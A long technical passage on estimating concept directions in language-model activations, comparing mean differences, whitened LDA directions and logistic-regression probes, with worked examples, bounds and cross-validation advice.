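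The agreement depends on having only two classes. Xenos and colleagues write the scatter of each concept's activations around a common centre as the concept's own covariance plus a rank-one term for the distance of its mean from that centre. With many concepts, the total covariance contains one such term per concept, and these point in different directions. Suppose the average activations for joy, contentment and anger lie at (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−6, 0) from their common mean, and W is the identity. Whitening the joy vector with W leaves it at (3, 1). The total covariance has variances 19 and 1.67, so whitening with it gives (0.16, 0.60), which is 57° away. Whitening with the total covariance suppresses the direction that separates anger from the two pleasant emotions, and most of the joy vector lies along that direction. Xenos and colleagues want this suppression for their contrastive projection,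 but someone who expects ordinary LDA should use W.

The third choice is the difference covariance D. Under the model, D equals Ξ + 2E because the shared context U cancels. In the example, D is twice the identity, so D⁻¹δ is (1, 0), which is parallel to δ.

| Covariance | Under the model | Rows in the example | Inverse times δ | Angle to δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class, W | U + Ξ/4 + E | (5.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5.5) | (1.10, −0.90) | 39° |
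| Total, T | W + δδᵀ/4 | (6.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5.5) | (0.71, −0.58) | 39° |
| Difference, D | Ξ + 2E | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 0° |

W and D are linked by an identity that holds for any paired data, whether or not the model is right:

W = (covariance of the pair averages) + D/4

The pair average is (h⁺ + h⁻)/2, and W is the average of the two class covariances. Whitening with W gives less weight to directions in which either the pair averages or the differences vary. Whitening with D gives less weight only to directions in which the differences vary. A researcher with matched data can compute the contributions of the pair averages and the differences to W separately, and see how much of W comes from context.

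Whitening with D returned δ only because the noise in the example is the same in all directions. In general, D⁻¹δ turns away from directions in which the concept's effect is inconsistent or the independent noise is large. It can turn the opposite way from the LDA direction, as it does in the four-city example, where δ is (2, 4), context varies in the first coordinate, and the concept's effect varies in the second. If we treat the four cities as the whole population and add independent noise of variance 0.1 to every coordinate, W has variances 20.1 and 1.1, and D has variances 0.2 and 4.2. The LDA direction is then 25° from δ, close to the second axis. Whitening with D gives a direction 58° from δ on the other side, close to the first axis.

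### When the directions agree

The LDA direction is parallel to δ exactly when δ is an *eigenvector* of W, a vector that W stretches or shrinks without turning. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma. If Wδ = λδ, then multiplying both sides by W⁻¹ and dividing by λ gives W⁻¹δ = δ/λ, which is parallel to δ. Conversely, if W⁻¹δ = cδ for some c, then multiplying by W and dividing by c gives Wδ = δ/c, so δ is an eigenvector.

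The same proof works for D, and for T as well, since the rank-one term along δ does not affect whether δ is an eigenvector.

**Equal variance in all directions.** If W is a multiple of the identity, every vector is an eigenvector, so whitening changes only a vector's length. Papers usually mention this case. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis et al., 2024) describes the difference of means as a special case of LDA with equal variance in all directions, and Braun gives the same condition. Fel and colleagues write that pattern and filter coincide only in this case. That is true if they must coincide for every possible concept, but for a single concept they coincide whenever its δ is an eigenvector of W.

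**Context orthogonal to δ.** If context never moves the activation along δ, then Uδ = 0, so U has no effect on Wδ, however large U is. The directions agree if Ξ/4 + E leaves the direction of δ unchanged, as it does when the noise is equal in all directions and there is no context-dependent shift. If context in the two-dimensional example varies along the second axis instead of the diagonal, W has variances 1 and 10, and W⁻¹δ is (2, 0), the same as δ. Whitening doesn't use the second coordinate, which still measures context, because the first no longer contains any context to remove.

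If all the context variation lies along δ, which is the first axis, the variances are 10 and 1 and W⁻¹δ is (0.2, 0). The two directions agree here too, but context now interferes directly with the concept, and a classifier can't correct for this because no other coordinate contains information about the context. The Mahalanobis separation is only 0.4, compared with 2.2 when context varies along the diagonal. A small angle between δ and W⁻¹δ therefore doesn't mean that context is harmless.

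Between these extremes, the angle follows a simple rule in two dimensions. If the variance along the context direction is κ times the variance across it, and δ makes an angle θ with the context direction, then the LDA direction makes an angle θ′ with

tan θ′ = κ tan θ

For κ = 10, as in the example:

| Angle between δ and the context direction | Angle between LDA direction and δ |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0° |
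| 5° | 36° |
| 18° | 55° |
| 45° | 39° |
| 80° | 9° |
| 90° | 0° |

Whitening rotates δ most when δ is close to the context direction but not exactly along it. Most of δ is then hard to distinguish from context, so the best classifier relies on the small part that is easy to distinguish. If δ is nearly orthogonal to the context direction, there is little to correct, so whitening rotates it only slightly.

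### How far apart they can be

With more than two dimensions, let κ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of W to the smallest, known as its *condition number*. Pham and colleagues prove that

cosine between δ and W⁻¹δ ≥ 1/κ

For δ of length 1, the cosine of the angle between δ and W⁻¹δ is δᵀW⁻¹δ divided by the length of W⁻¹δ. The numerator is at least the smallest eigenvalue of W⁻¹, and the denominator is at most the largest, so the cosine is at least their ratio, 1/κ. This bound is positive, so whitening always turns the mean difference by less than 90°.

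The bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that do not occur together. The numerator reaches its minimum when δ lies along the direction of highest variance, and the denominator reaches its maximum when δ lies along the direction of lowest variance. A sharper bound considers both at once. Let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of W⁻¹. Every eigenvalue λ lies between them, so (λ − a)(b − λ) is at least zero, which rearranges to

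λ² + ab ≤ (a + b)λ

Multiply this by the squared component of δ along the corresponding eigenvector, then add up over all eigenvectors:

‖W⁻¹δ‖² + ab‖δ‖² ≤ (a + b) δᵀW⁻¹δ

The left side is a sum of two squares, so it is at least 2√(ab) ‖W⁻¹δ‖ ‖δ‖. Dividing both sides by the two lengths and by a + b, and using b/a = κ, gives

cosine ≥ 2√(ab)/(a + b) = 2√κ/(1 + κ)

This is a form of the Kantorovich inequality. Some vectors attain equality, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about δ. Gustafson (2015), in *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications*, calls the vectors that a matrix rotates through the largest angle its *antieigenvectors* and gives a formula for them. For W⁻¹, they combine the directions of highest and lowest variance, and the high-variance component makes up κ/(1 + κ) of their squared length.

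| κ | Lower bound 1/κ | Sharp lower bound | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 19° |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 55° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 79° |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 86° |

The bounds guarantee a cosine of at least 0.9 only when κ is about 2.5 or less. Within-class covariances of real activations are unlikely to have a κ this small, since κ compares the most and least variable of several thousand directions. The bounds therefore rule out a 90° turn but guarantee little more.

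The actual angle depends on how δ is spread over the eigenvectors. If pᵢ is the share of δ's squared length along an eigenvector with variance λᵢ, then

cosine = (Σ pᵢ/λᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ/λᵢ²)

By this formula, a small component of δ in a quiet direction can affect the whitened result much more than a small component in a noisy one. Suppose that 1 per cent of δ's squared length lies in a direction of variance 100 and the rest in directions of variance 1. Whitening nearly removes the noisy component, which turns δ by only about 6°. If instead 99 per cent of the squared length lies in directions of variance 100 and 1 per cent in a direction of variance 1, whitening turns δ by 79°, and the quiet component's share of the squared length rises from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

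A single strong context direction may therefore matter less than expected. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one from the other rotates the remaining vector by about 1°. Context rotates δ by a large angle only if it overlaps substantially with δ, either along one direction or along many combined.

Not much is known about how real concept shifts are spread over the eigenvectors of W. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, cite earlier findings that a few dimensions dominate the variance of language-model activations, which suggests a large κ. They also measured where concept directions lie, but relative to a matrix derived from the model's unembedding instead of W. The unembedding is the final layer, which turns an activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary. For 27 word-level concepts,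 such as verb forms and grammatical categories, they averaged differences between paired words in 17 models. In every model, the directions lay mostly where the unembedding has low variance. Random directions in the same space showed some of this pattern, but the concept directions showed it more strongly in 13 of the models.

If the same held for W, δ would mostly avoid the noisiest directions, and those directions would cause little turning. This is a guess, because the unembedding matrix does not describe how activations vary with context. Acharya and colleagues also found the pattern with linear probes, which they trained to rule out subtraction as the cause. The probes are weaker evidence about where δ lies than they seem, because a probe can favour low-variance directions even when δ does not. A direct check would compute the shares pᵢ from a dataset's own within-class covariance.

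### When logistic regression gives the same direction

Most probes are fitted by logistic regression, which never computes a covariance. It models the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the positive class's probability to the negative class's, as a linear function of h. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the true log-odds are linear in h, and *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) gives their coefficient vector as W⁻¹δ. With unlimited data and no penalty on the size of the coefficients, logistic regression finds this same vector.

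Marks and Tegmark prove the same result for their whitened probe. Their theorem fixes the length of the coefficient vector at 1, but the result requires that length to vary. At a fixed length, the loss also depends on the overall scale of the scores, and the best direction is generally not W⁻¹δ.

The agreement also holds for non-normal activations if both classes have the same *elliptical* distribution around their means, meaning one that looks the same from every angle after whitening. The classes must also overlap enough for the fit to have a finite solution. If the best coefficient vector in whitened coordinates did not point along the line through the two class means, its mirror image across that line would have the same loss by symmetry. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so the average of the two vectors, which does point along the line, would have a lower loss. The best vector must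 therefore point along the line, which corresponds to the direction of W⁻¹δ in the original coordinates. Heavy-tailed activations can satisfy these conditions, although the fitted vector may then differ in length from W⁻¹δ.

Real contexts often cluster by topic or template, so their distribution is not elliptical. Logistic regression and LDA can then find different directions even with unlimited data. LDA uses every activation through the means and the covariance, while logistic regression depends most on activations near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) describes logistic regression as the more flexible of the two when the normal model is wrong.

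The difference may still be small compared with the angle to δ. In the original four-city example without noise, the second coordinate separates true sentences, at 11 or above, from false ones, at 9 or below. Unpenalised logistic regression on the eight activations converges to the direction with the widest margin, which is (0, 1). The LDA direction, (0.075, 3), is 1.4° from that direction, while the mean difference is 27° from it.

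### Why matched training data do not stop the turn

A probe trained on perfectly matched pairs still needs a correction for context. Matching balances context between the classes, which removes it from the difference of class means, but the probe scores individual activations, and each of these still contains its own context component.

If a pair in the two-dimensional example has its context one standard deviation along the diagonal, then u = (2.12, 2.12). Without noise, and measured from the overall centre, the positive activation is (3.12, 2.12) and the negative one is (1.12, 2.12), so their difference is exactly δ. But both activations score positive along δ, so a classifier with its threshold at the centre puts both in the positive class. A classifier that instead scores them by the first coordinate minus 0.82 times the second gets 1.39 and −0.61, so it classifies both correctly. Having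 the partner in the training set does not help the first classifier, because it scores each activation separately.

The argument also holds in general. The training loss of an ordinary probe is a sum with one term per prompt, so with unlimited data it depends only on the distributions of positive and negative activations. Pairing prompts by context changes neither distribution, as long as both classes draw on the same population of contexts. A probe trained on matched pairs therefore converges to the same direction as one trained on unrelated prompts from that population. In the example, that direction is 39° from δ.

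Matching still matters if the two classes would otherwise have different contexts. Suppose the average contexts differ by 2 units along the diagonal, and context varies around each average as before. The unpaired mean difference is then (3.41, 1.41), which is 22° from δ. Whitening it gives (1.24, −0.76), only 8° from the LDA direction for balanced contexts. Whitening protects against this gap because it divides anything along the diagonal by 10, including the bias. It would not protect against a gap along a direction in which context varies little within each class. For example, if every positive prompt came from one template and every negative prompt from another, the difference between the templates would not appear in W, and whitening could make the bias relatively larger.

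Pairing changes the classifier only if the training procedure uses the pairs, as logistic regression on the paired differences does. Its two classes, h⁺ − h⁻ and h⁻ − h⁺, have means δ and −δ and the same covariance D. If the differences are normally distributed, the population direction is D⁻¹δ. This direction contains no correction for shared context, and in the two-dimensional example it is the same as the direction of δ. The classifier is trained to identify which member of a pair is positive, so its score is designed for cases where both members are available.

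## Fitting classifiers with few prompts and many dimensions

Whitening requires the within-class covariance W, which a researcher has to estimate from the prompts. With 50 matched pairs and 4,096 entries per activation, that means estimating 8.4 million variances and covariances from 100 vectors. Call the estimate S and the difference of class means Δ. Fifty activations vary around their own mean in at most 49 directions, so the two classes together vary in at most 98. S therefore has zero variance along at least 3,998 directions and has no inverse.

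Adding enough prompts to make S invertible does not make it accurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the researcher has about 8,200 prompts, twice as many as dimensions. The eigenvalues of S then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. Whitening divides by these eigenvalues, so it magnifies directions whose variance the sample underestimates, by up to almost twelvefold, and shrinks those whose variance it overestimates, to as little as a third, though all directions should count equally.

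### From the mean difference to the whitened direction

The usual remedy is to add a constant γ to every variance before inverting:

(S + γI)⁻¹Δ

This divides the component of Δ along each eigenvector of S by λ + γ, where λ is the sample variance along that eigenvector. Components with λ far above γ are still downweighted, while those with λ far below γ are all divided by about γ. When γ is much larger than every λ, all the divisors are nearly equal, so the result points in nearly the same direction as Δ.

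The two-dimensional example from the previous section, with variances of 10 and 1, shows the path in between. Here the covariance is known exactly.

| γ | Angle to δ | Gap² / variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39° | 2.2 |
| 1 | 35° | 2.1 |
| 10 | 16° | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2° | 0.78 |
| Very large | 0° | 0.73 |

Pham and colleagues point out that adding γ lowers the condition number, which tightens the bound on the angle. If the eigenvalues of S run from 0 to 100, for example, γ = 100 gives a condition number of 2, so the cosine with Δ is at least 0.94.

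When S has no inverse, a very small γ makes the zero-variance directions dominate the result, because their components are divided by γ alone. As γ approaches zero, the direction approaches Δ with its components along the 98 sampled directions removed. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, call this the *maximal data piling* direction, because all training examples of a class project to a single point on it.

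Some researchers instead use a pseudo-inverse of S, which inverts the non-zero variances and discards the directions with zero variance. The result lies in the span of the 98 sampled directions, at right angles to the small-γ limit. Two programs that both compute "LDA" can therefore return perpendicular vectors from the same data.

The next table compares them for 4,096 dimensions, assuming equal true variance in all directions and exactly known class means. Under these assumptions, the correct LDA direction is δ, and any loss comes from estimating the covariance.

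| Prompts in total | Cosine with δ, very small γ | Cosine with δ, pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 2,050 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4,100 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 8,200 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 41,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 100 prompts, using a small γ does little harm because it removes only 98 of 4,096 directions. The harm is greatest when there are about as many prompts as dimensions, because S then has many variances that are tiny but not zero. Collecting 40 times as much data while keeping the same tiny γ can therefore produce a much worse direction. A larger γ prevents this. In real activations, where context may dominate a few directions, a moderate γ can suppress those and treat the rest about equally.

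In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) proved that the worst-case error rate of the pseudo-inverse version approaches one half as the number of dimensions per example grows without limit. Their proof uses the fact that the sampled directions contain only a small share of the squared length of Δ. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) strengthens the result by showing that Fisher's rule already fails to approach the best possible error if the ratio of examples to dimensions stays below a constant smaller than 1.

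Bickel and Levina instead ignore correlations and divide each coordinate of Δ by its own variance. This needs just 4,096 variances, and the number of examples only has to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. They report that this method did much better than Fisher's rule on gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. But it can't remove context by subtracting one coordinate from another, which the LDA direction does in the two-dimensional example.

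### Where logistic regression starts and ends

Logistic regression follows a similar path during training. At w = 0 the classifier gives every prompt a probability of one half. Each positive activation then pulls w towards itself and each negative one pushes it away, all with equal strength. Im and Li show that with balanced classes and no intercept, the first gradient step gives

w = (η/4) Δ

where η is the learning rate. The first step therefore points exactly along the mean difference.

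If the classes are unbalanced, the centre m enters the step. With 60 per cent positive prompts, the step points along 0.2m + 0.5δ if the contexts average out. For the four-city values m = (10, 10) and δ = (2, 4), this direction is (3, 4), about 10° from δ. Subtracting the overall mean from the activations first removes m from the step.

While the scores are still small, each later step adds approximately (η/4)(Δ − Tw), where T is the total sample covariance of the centred activations. The steps stop changing w once Tw = Δ, when w is the whitened direction. Components of w along high-variance directions settle early while those along low-variance directions keep growing, so t steps have roughly the effect of γ = 4/(ηt). Stopping early or strongly penalising the size of w keeps the direction near Δ, as a large γ does.

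Many researchers also scale each coordinate to unit variance before training. In the original coordinates, the first training step is then Δ with each coordinate divided by its variance. This is essentially Bickel and Levina's direction rather than the mean difference.

With few prompts, the classes are separable, so training doesn't stop at a whitened direction. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that when dimensions far outnumber examples, a linear rule can almost always fit the training labels without error. This is true even of random labels, so perfect training accuracy isn't evidence that the rule has found the concept.

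Once w separates the classes, doubling its length always lowers the loss, so w grows forever and only its direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. An example on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−score), so as w grows, the examples nearest the boundary come to outweigh all others.

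The distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving the distance left after 1,000 steps means training for about a million. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the vector while slowly rotating it. If training stops when the loss looks small, the probe's direction is therefore somewhere between the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction, depending on the learning rate and stopping rule. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent without a fixed penalty, and Soudry and colleagues note that optimisers such as Adam can converge to other directions.

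Support vector machines, which maximise the margin directly, have a similar setting, a constant C that controls how heavily errors are penalised. Carmichael and Marron prove that when the classes are balanced and C is below a certain value, the direction is exactly the mean difference. On separable data, it becomes exactly the maximum-margin direction once C is large enough. In one of their examples, giving one class a single extra point made the machine assign every point to that class at small C. The direction was still close to the mean difference, so the errors came from the classification threshold.

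### Logistic regression on paired differences

Matched pairs allow a different fit. Give pair i its own intercept aᵢ, which absorbs whatever its context adds to the score, and write the log-odds that an activation is positive as aᵢ + w·h. Given that exactly one member of the pair is positive, the probability that it is h⁺ is

exp(aᵢ + w·h⁺) / [exp(aᵢ + w·h⁺) + exp(aᵢ + w·h⁻)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−w·(h⁺ − h⁻))]

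Each pair's intercept aᵢ cancels, along with any context that only adds to the activation. This leaves logistic regression on the differences, without an intercept. Statisticians call it *conditional logistic regression*, and epidemiologists have used it since the late 1970s to compare patients with matched controls. Adding an intercept to this regression would spoil the fit, because every difference has the same label and the intercept could fit them all by growing without limit while w stayed at zero. Estimating every aᵢ instead of cancelling it gives a w twice as long in the same direction.

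The paired fit and the pooled fit on individual activations both take their first step along Δ when started from zero, but their endpoints differ. On separable data, the pooled fit ends at the difference between a weighted average of the positive activations and a weighted average of the negative ones, with weights that bring the two averages as close together as possible. In the original four-city example, these averages are Lagos's true sentence, (13, 11), and an equal mix of the false sentences for Lagos and Lima, (13, 9). Their difference is (0, 2). Because the two averages contain different mixes of cities, they have a context difference of −2 in the first coordinate, which cancels the concept's shift there.

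The paired fit can't do this because both members of a pair always have the same weight. It ends at the shortest weighted average of the differences, (2, 2).

In high dimensions, a classifier fit to paired differences may end close to its starting direction, the mean of those differences. The maximum-margin direction is the shortest weighted average of the differences. If the errors in the differences are equally long and perpendicular to δ and to each other, this average gives every pair the same weight, so it equals the mean.

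### Folds that keep pairs and topics whole

Researchers usually estimate accuracy by splitting the data into parts, or *folds*, and testing a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. If a split puts the two activations of a pair in different folds, the classifier tested on one has been trained on the other, which has the same context but the opposite label.

Suppose a mean-difference classifier is fitted to n pairs with only h⁻ held out from one of them, and different contexts are nearly perpendicular. The partner of h⁻ has the same context and contributes it to the positive mean with weight 1/n. This raises the score of h⁻ by ‖u‖²/n, while the concept lowers it by ‖δ‖²/2. In the running example, ‖u‖² is typically 100 and ‖δ‖² is 4. With 50 pairs, both terms equal 2 and the classifier performs at chance. With 25 pairs, the context term is 4 and the classifier gets most held-out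 activations wrong. Holding out both partners removes the context term and restores the correct sign of the scores.

Splitting a topic between the training and test sets has the opposite effect, making the classifier look more accurate than it would on a new topic. Pairs on the same topic may share part of the context-dependent shift ξ, with the same sign relative to the label in each pair, so the classifier can learn that part from the training pairs and use it on the test pairs.

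Brain researchers face the same choice about how to split their data. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) explains that when a classifier has to distinguish animate from inanimate objects, ordinary folds put some recordings of the same object, such as a car, in the training set and others in the test set. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) proposes testing each trained classifier twice, once on stimuli it has seen and once on new ones. With prompts, the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen topics would measure how much the classifier gains from having seen a topic in training.

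Holding out whole pairs does not always make cross-validation reliable. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four runs of a brain-imaging experiment, each containing conditions A and B. The signal is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so both conditions average 15. If a run in which A came first is held out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining three, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. The held-out run has A at 10 and B at 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens in every fold, so the accuracy is 0 per cent.

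Answer letters that are balanced over a whole dataset can cause this too. Holding out equal numbers of pairs with each arrangement of the letters keeps the training set balanced. Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the same analysis on the design variables alone. Here, a classifier that receives only the answer letter should score 50 per cent.

### Split-half agreement

Accuracy does not measure how well n pairs determine the direction. Split-half agreement, written r from here on, does.

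Each half has n/2 pairs, so its squared sampling error is about 2·trace/n, where the trace is again that for one paired difference. The errors of the two halves are independent and, in high dimensions, nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖δ‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖δ‖² + 2·trace/n. Dividing gives

r = ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2·trace/n)

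For the full sample, the earlier formula gives a squared cosine with δ of ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + trace/n). Solving the first formula for trace/n and inserting it here gives

cosine with δ = √(2r / (1 + r))

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict the reliability of a whole test from its halves. In the running example with 50 pairs, r is 0.93 and the cosine is 0.98. An r of 0.5 still corresponds to a cosine of 0.82, and an r of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.43. In all these formulas, δ is whatever the estimate converges to, including any companion effect or context gap.

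All pairs from the same topic must also go in the same half. In the earlier example with ten topics of five pairs each, splitting by topic gives an r of about 0.86 and a correct cosine of 0.96. Splitting at random puts every topic's shared error into both halves, which raises r to about 0.95 and the apparent cosine to 0.99.

### Sentiment in three languages

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured agreement and accuracy on the same data. For English, Hausa and Yoruba, they used 100 pairs of messages over 25 topics, each pair with one pleased and one annoyed message about the same thing. They ran these through three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen, which had 60 pairs, to measure agreement over 100 random splits that kept each topic's pairs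 together. They also trained logistic regression probes on the first ten topics and tested them on the other fifteen.

These are the results at the final token:

| Language | Split-half agreement, four models | Implied cosine with δ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 97 to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 77 to 87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 63 to 74% |

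The implied cosines come from the formula above, whose assumptions may not hold exactly in these models. The lowest agreement was 0.101 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.30), for the smallest Gemma model on Yoruba. The probe at the same layer was still 62.5 per cent accurate (interval 54 to 72 per cent).

Accuracy above chance is compatible with low agreement. Under the model, the agreement r is the square of each half's cosine with δ, so an r of 0.10 means a cosine of about 0.32. Both estimates contain some of the concept, but their errors point in unrelated directions. Said and colleagues suggest that agreement may also be low because different topics contain different predictive features, but their experiment does not test this.

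They then compared mean differences with probe weights, using the same layers and the same halves of the fifteen topics for both, and converting the weights back to the original coordinates. They did this for 23 combinations of model, language and readout (either the final token or an average over all tokens). The mean differences agreed better between halves than the probe weights did in all 23 combinations, and the interval for the gap in agreement excluded zero in 17.

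| Combination | Mean differences | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, English, final token | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, English, token average | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa, final token | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| AfroLlama, English, token average | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba, final token | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Median of all 23 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

One would expect this if the probes magnify poorly estimated directions of low variance. But the comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose layers where mean differences agreed well. They also fixed the strength of the probes' penalty, and a stronger one might have made the weights more stable.

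The order of the languages is fairly reliable for these texts. When the researchers repeated the choice of topics twenty times, English came first and Yoruba last in all 77 complete comparisons at the final token, though these comparisons reuse the same pairs. The models split Yoruba words into more tokens and have probably also seen less Yoruba text, but three languages are too few to separate these two possible causes of the order.

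Agreement also helps interpret a cosine between directions from different datasets. If two datasets have the same δ and independent errors, the expected cosine between their estimated directions is the product of each direction's cosine with δ. For native and machine-translated Hausa texts in Gemma 4 E4B, the expected cosine is 0.82 but the observed cosine was 0.58, which suggests that the directions differ by more than sampling error. The observed cosine between directions from native texts and from the same texts translated into English and back exceeded the expected value in all 15 comparisons, presumably because the two versions share their errors.

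The missing 24th combination shows that high agreement can be misleading. For AfroLlama on Yoruba with token averages, layer 2 had an agreement of 0.943 on the ten selection topics. The researchers also computed a length direction by averaging the two activations in each pair and subtracting the mean for short pairs from the mean for long ones. Its absolute cosine with the supposed sentiment direction was 0.997. Their rule excluded any layer where this overlap reached 0.15, and no layer passed. If annoyed messages tend to be longer or shorter than pleased ones, length is a companion effect that recurs in every half of the data.

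## Estimating from pairs and reading from a single prompt

Researchers can use matched pairs to estimate a direction and then score new prompts one at a time. They can also use pairs when taking a reading, by scoring the difference between the two prompts' activations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs only to estimate its direction. Each of the 16 pairs presents a task both as a user's request and as a test. The study then applies the direction to four separate datasets of unpaired prompts.

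No matter how well the pairs estimate the direction w, the score of a single prompt, w·h, still includes the contribution of that prompt's own context, w·u. Removing this term requires scoring the prompt together with its partner, because u cancels in w·(h⁺ − h⁻).

### Accuracy with and without a partner

The two-dimensional example, in which δ is (2, 0) and context varies along the diagonal, shows how much a partner is worth. Suppose context and noise are normally distributed and the two classes are equally common. With a threshold halfway between the class averages, the reading of a single prompt is correct with probability

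Φ(gap / (2 × standard deviation))

where gap is the distance between the average scores and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Along δ, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is √5.5, which gives 67 per cent. Along the LDA direction, the squared gap divided by the variance is 2.2, which gives 77 per cent.

When both members of a pair are present, the task is to decide which one is positive. The difference between their scores along δ has mean 2, and its variance is 2 because only the noise of the two members remains. The decision is correct when this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92 per cent.

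Part of the gain comes from having two prompts with opposite labels, even if they share nothing:

| Available at reading | Along δ | Along the LDA direction |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 67% | 77% |
| One positive and one negative prompt with unrelated contexts | 73% | 85% |
| Two partners | 92% | 86% |

For partners, δ is the better direction. The subtraction removes all context from the second coordinate, so the LDA direction's correction only adds noise.

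A partner helps most when no other coordinate measures the context. If all the context variation lay along δ, reading a single prompt along either δ or the LDA direction would be 62 per cent accurate, but comparing it with its partner would still be 92 per cent accurate. If the variation lay along the diagonal with variance 99 instead of 9, reading a single prompt would be 56 per cent accurate along δ and 76 per cent accurate along the LDA direction.

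The same vector can therefore be 92 per cent accurate at picking out the positive member of a pair but only 67 per cent accurate at classifying single prompts. A paper that reports only the pairwise accuracy has not measured how well the direction classifies single prompts.

### When a partner is available

Reading from a pair is practical if researchers can construct the second prompt without knowing the answer. Contrast-consistent search does this by appending both "Yes" and "No" to every question. To make a prediction, Burns and colleagues average p(h⁺) and 1 − p(h⁻). The average exceeds one half exactly when p(h⁺) is larger than p(h⁻), which for a linear probe means that w·(h⁺ − h⁻) is positive. Context that only adds the same vector to both activations therefore can't change the prediction, though it can change the stated probability. For example, if the two log-odds are 1 and −1, the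 average is 0.73, but it falls to 0.61 if context adds 2 to both.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models that judge which of two texts is better. They end one copy of the prompt with "Choice 1" and the other with "Choice 2", subtract the mean activation for each ending, and classify the difference between the two copies. In nearly every comparison, the probes agreed with human raters more often than the models' direct answers did. The probes also needed no more compute, because the researchers already had to ask each question twice to correct for the order of the options. These comparisons don't include single-prompt probes, so they don't measure how much the cancellation contributed.

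Several attempts at the same problem can also serve as partners. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They centred activations within each programming problem, fitted a mean difference between passing and failing attempts, and measured how often a passing attempt outscored a failing one at the same problem. This happened 84.2% of the time for DiffuCoder-7B, although only 19 problems had both kinds of attempt. Centring affects the fitted direction, but once that direction is fixed, centring can't change the ranking because it subtracts the same vector from both attempts. Someone could use these scores to choose among several programs for the same problem, but judging a single program would require a threshold that works across problems, which the ranking does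 not test.

Researchers can also remove context at both stages. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question. One analysis fits directions to the differences between each question's two answers, which removes anything the question adds to both. Another leaves the directions unchanged and gives each new question its own intercept when analysing the scores.

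Neither step removes what differs within a pair. Lu's models usually judged their correct answers to be correct, so this self-judgement tended to vary with correctness. When the two disagreed, a plain mean difference between correct and incorrect answers tracked the self-judgement in all eight tests across domains. It tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected.

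### The copied-digit study

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, measured the gap between the two kinds of reading in language models. As a sanity check, Merin first tested whether a probe at the last token of a maths question could read a digit that appeared in the question. It was correct 40.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as always guessing the most common digit. A probe on the digit's own token read it perfectly, but three tokens later accuracy was at chance. It looked as if the digit had not reached the end of the prompt.

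To test this, Merin built 137 families of prompts from 77 questions. Each family contains ten copies of one word problem that differ only in the last digit of one number, so a problem that mentions 36 stickers might appear with 30 to 39. The copies match token for token except at that digit, so any difference between their later activations must come from the digit.

The four models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, which are standard transformers, and Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B, which run the same layers up to four times. Merin compared three ways of reading the digit at the last prompt token:

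- The *standard probe* is a logistic regression on the leading 256 principal components of single activations.
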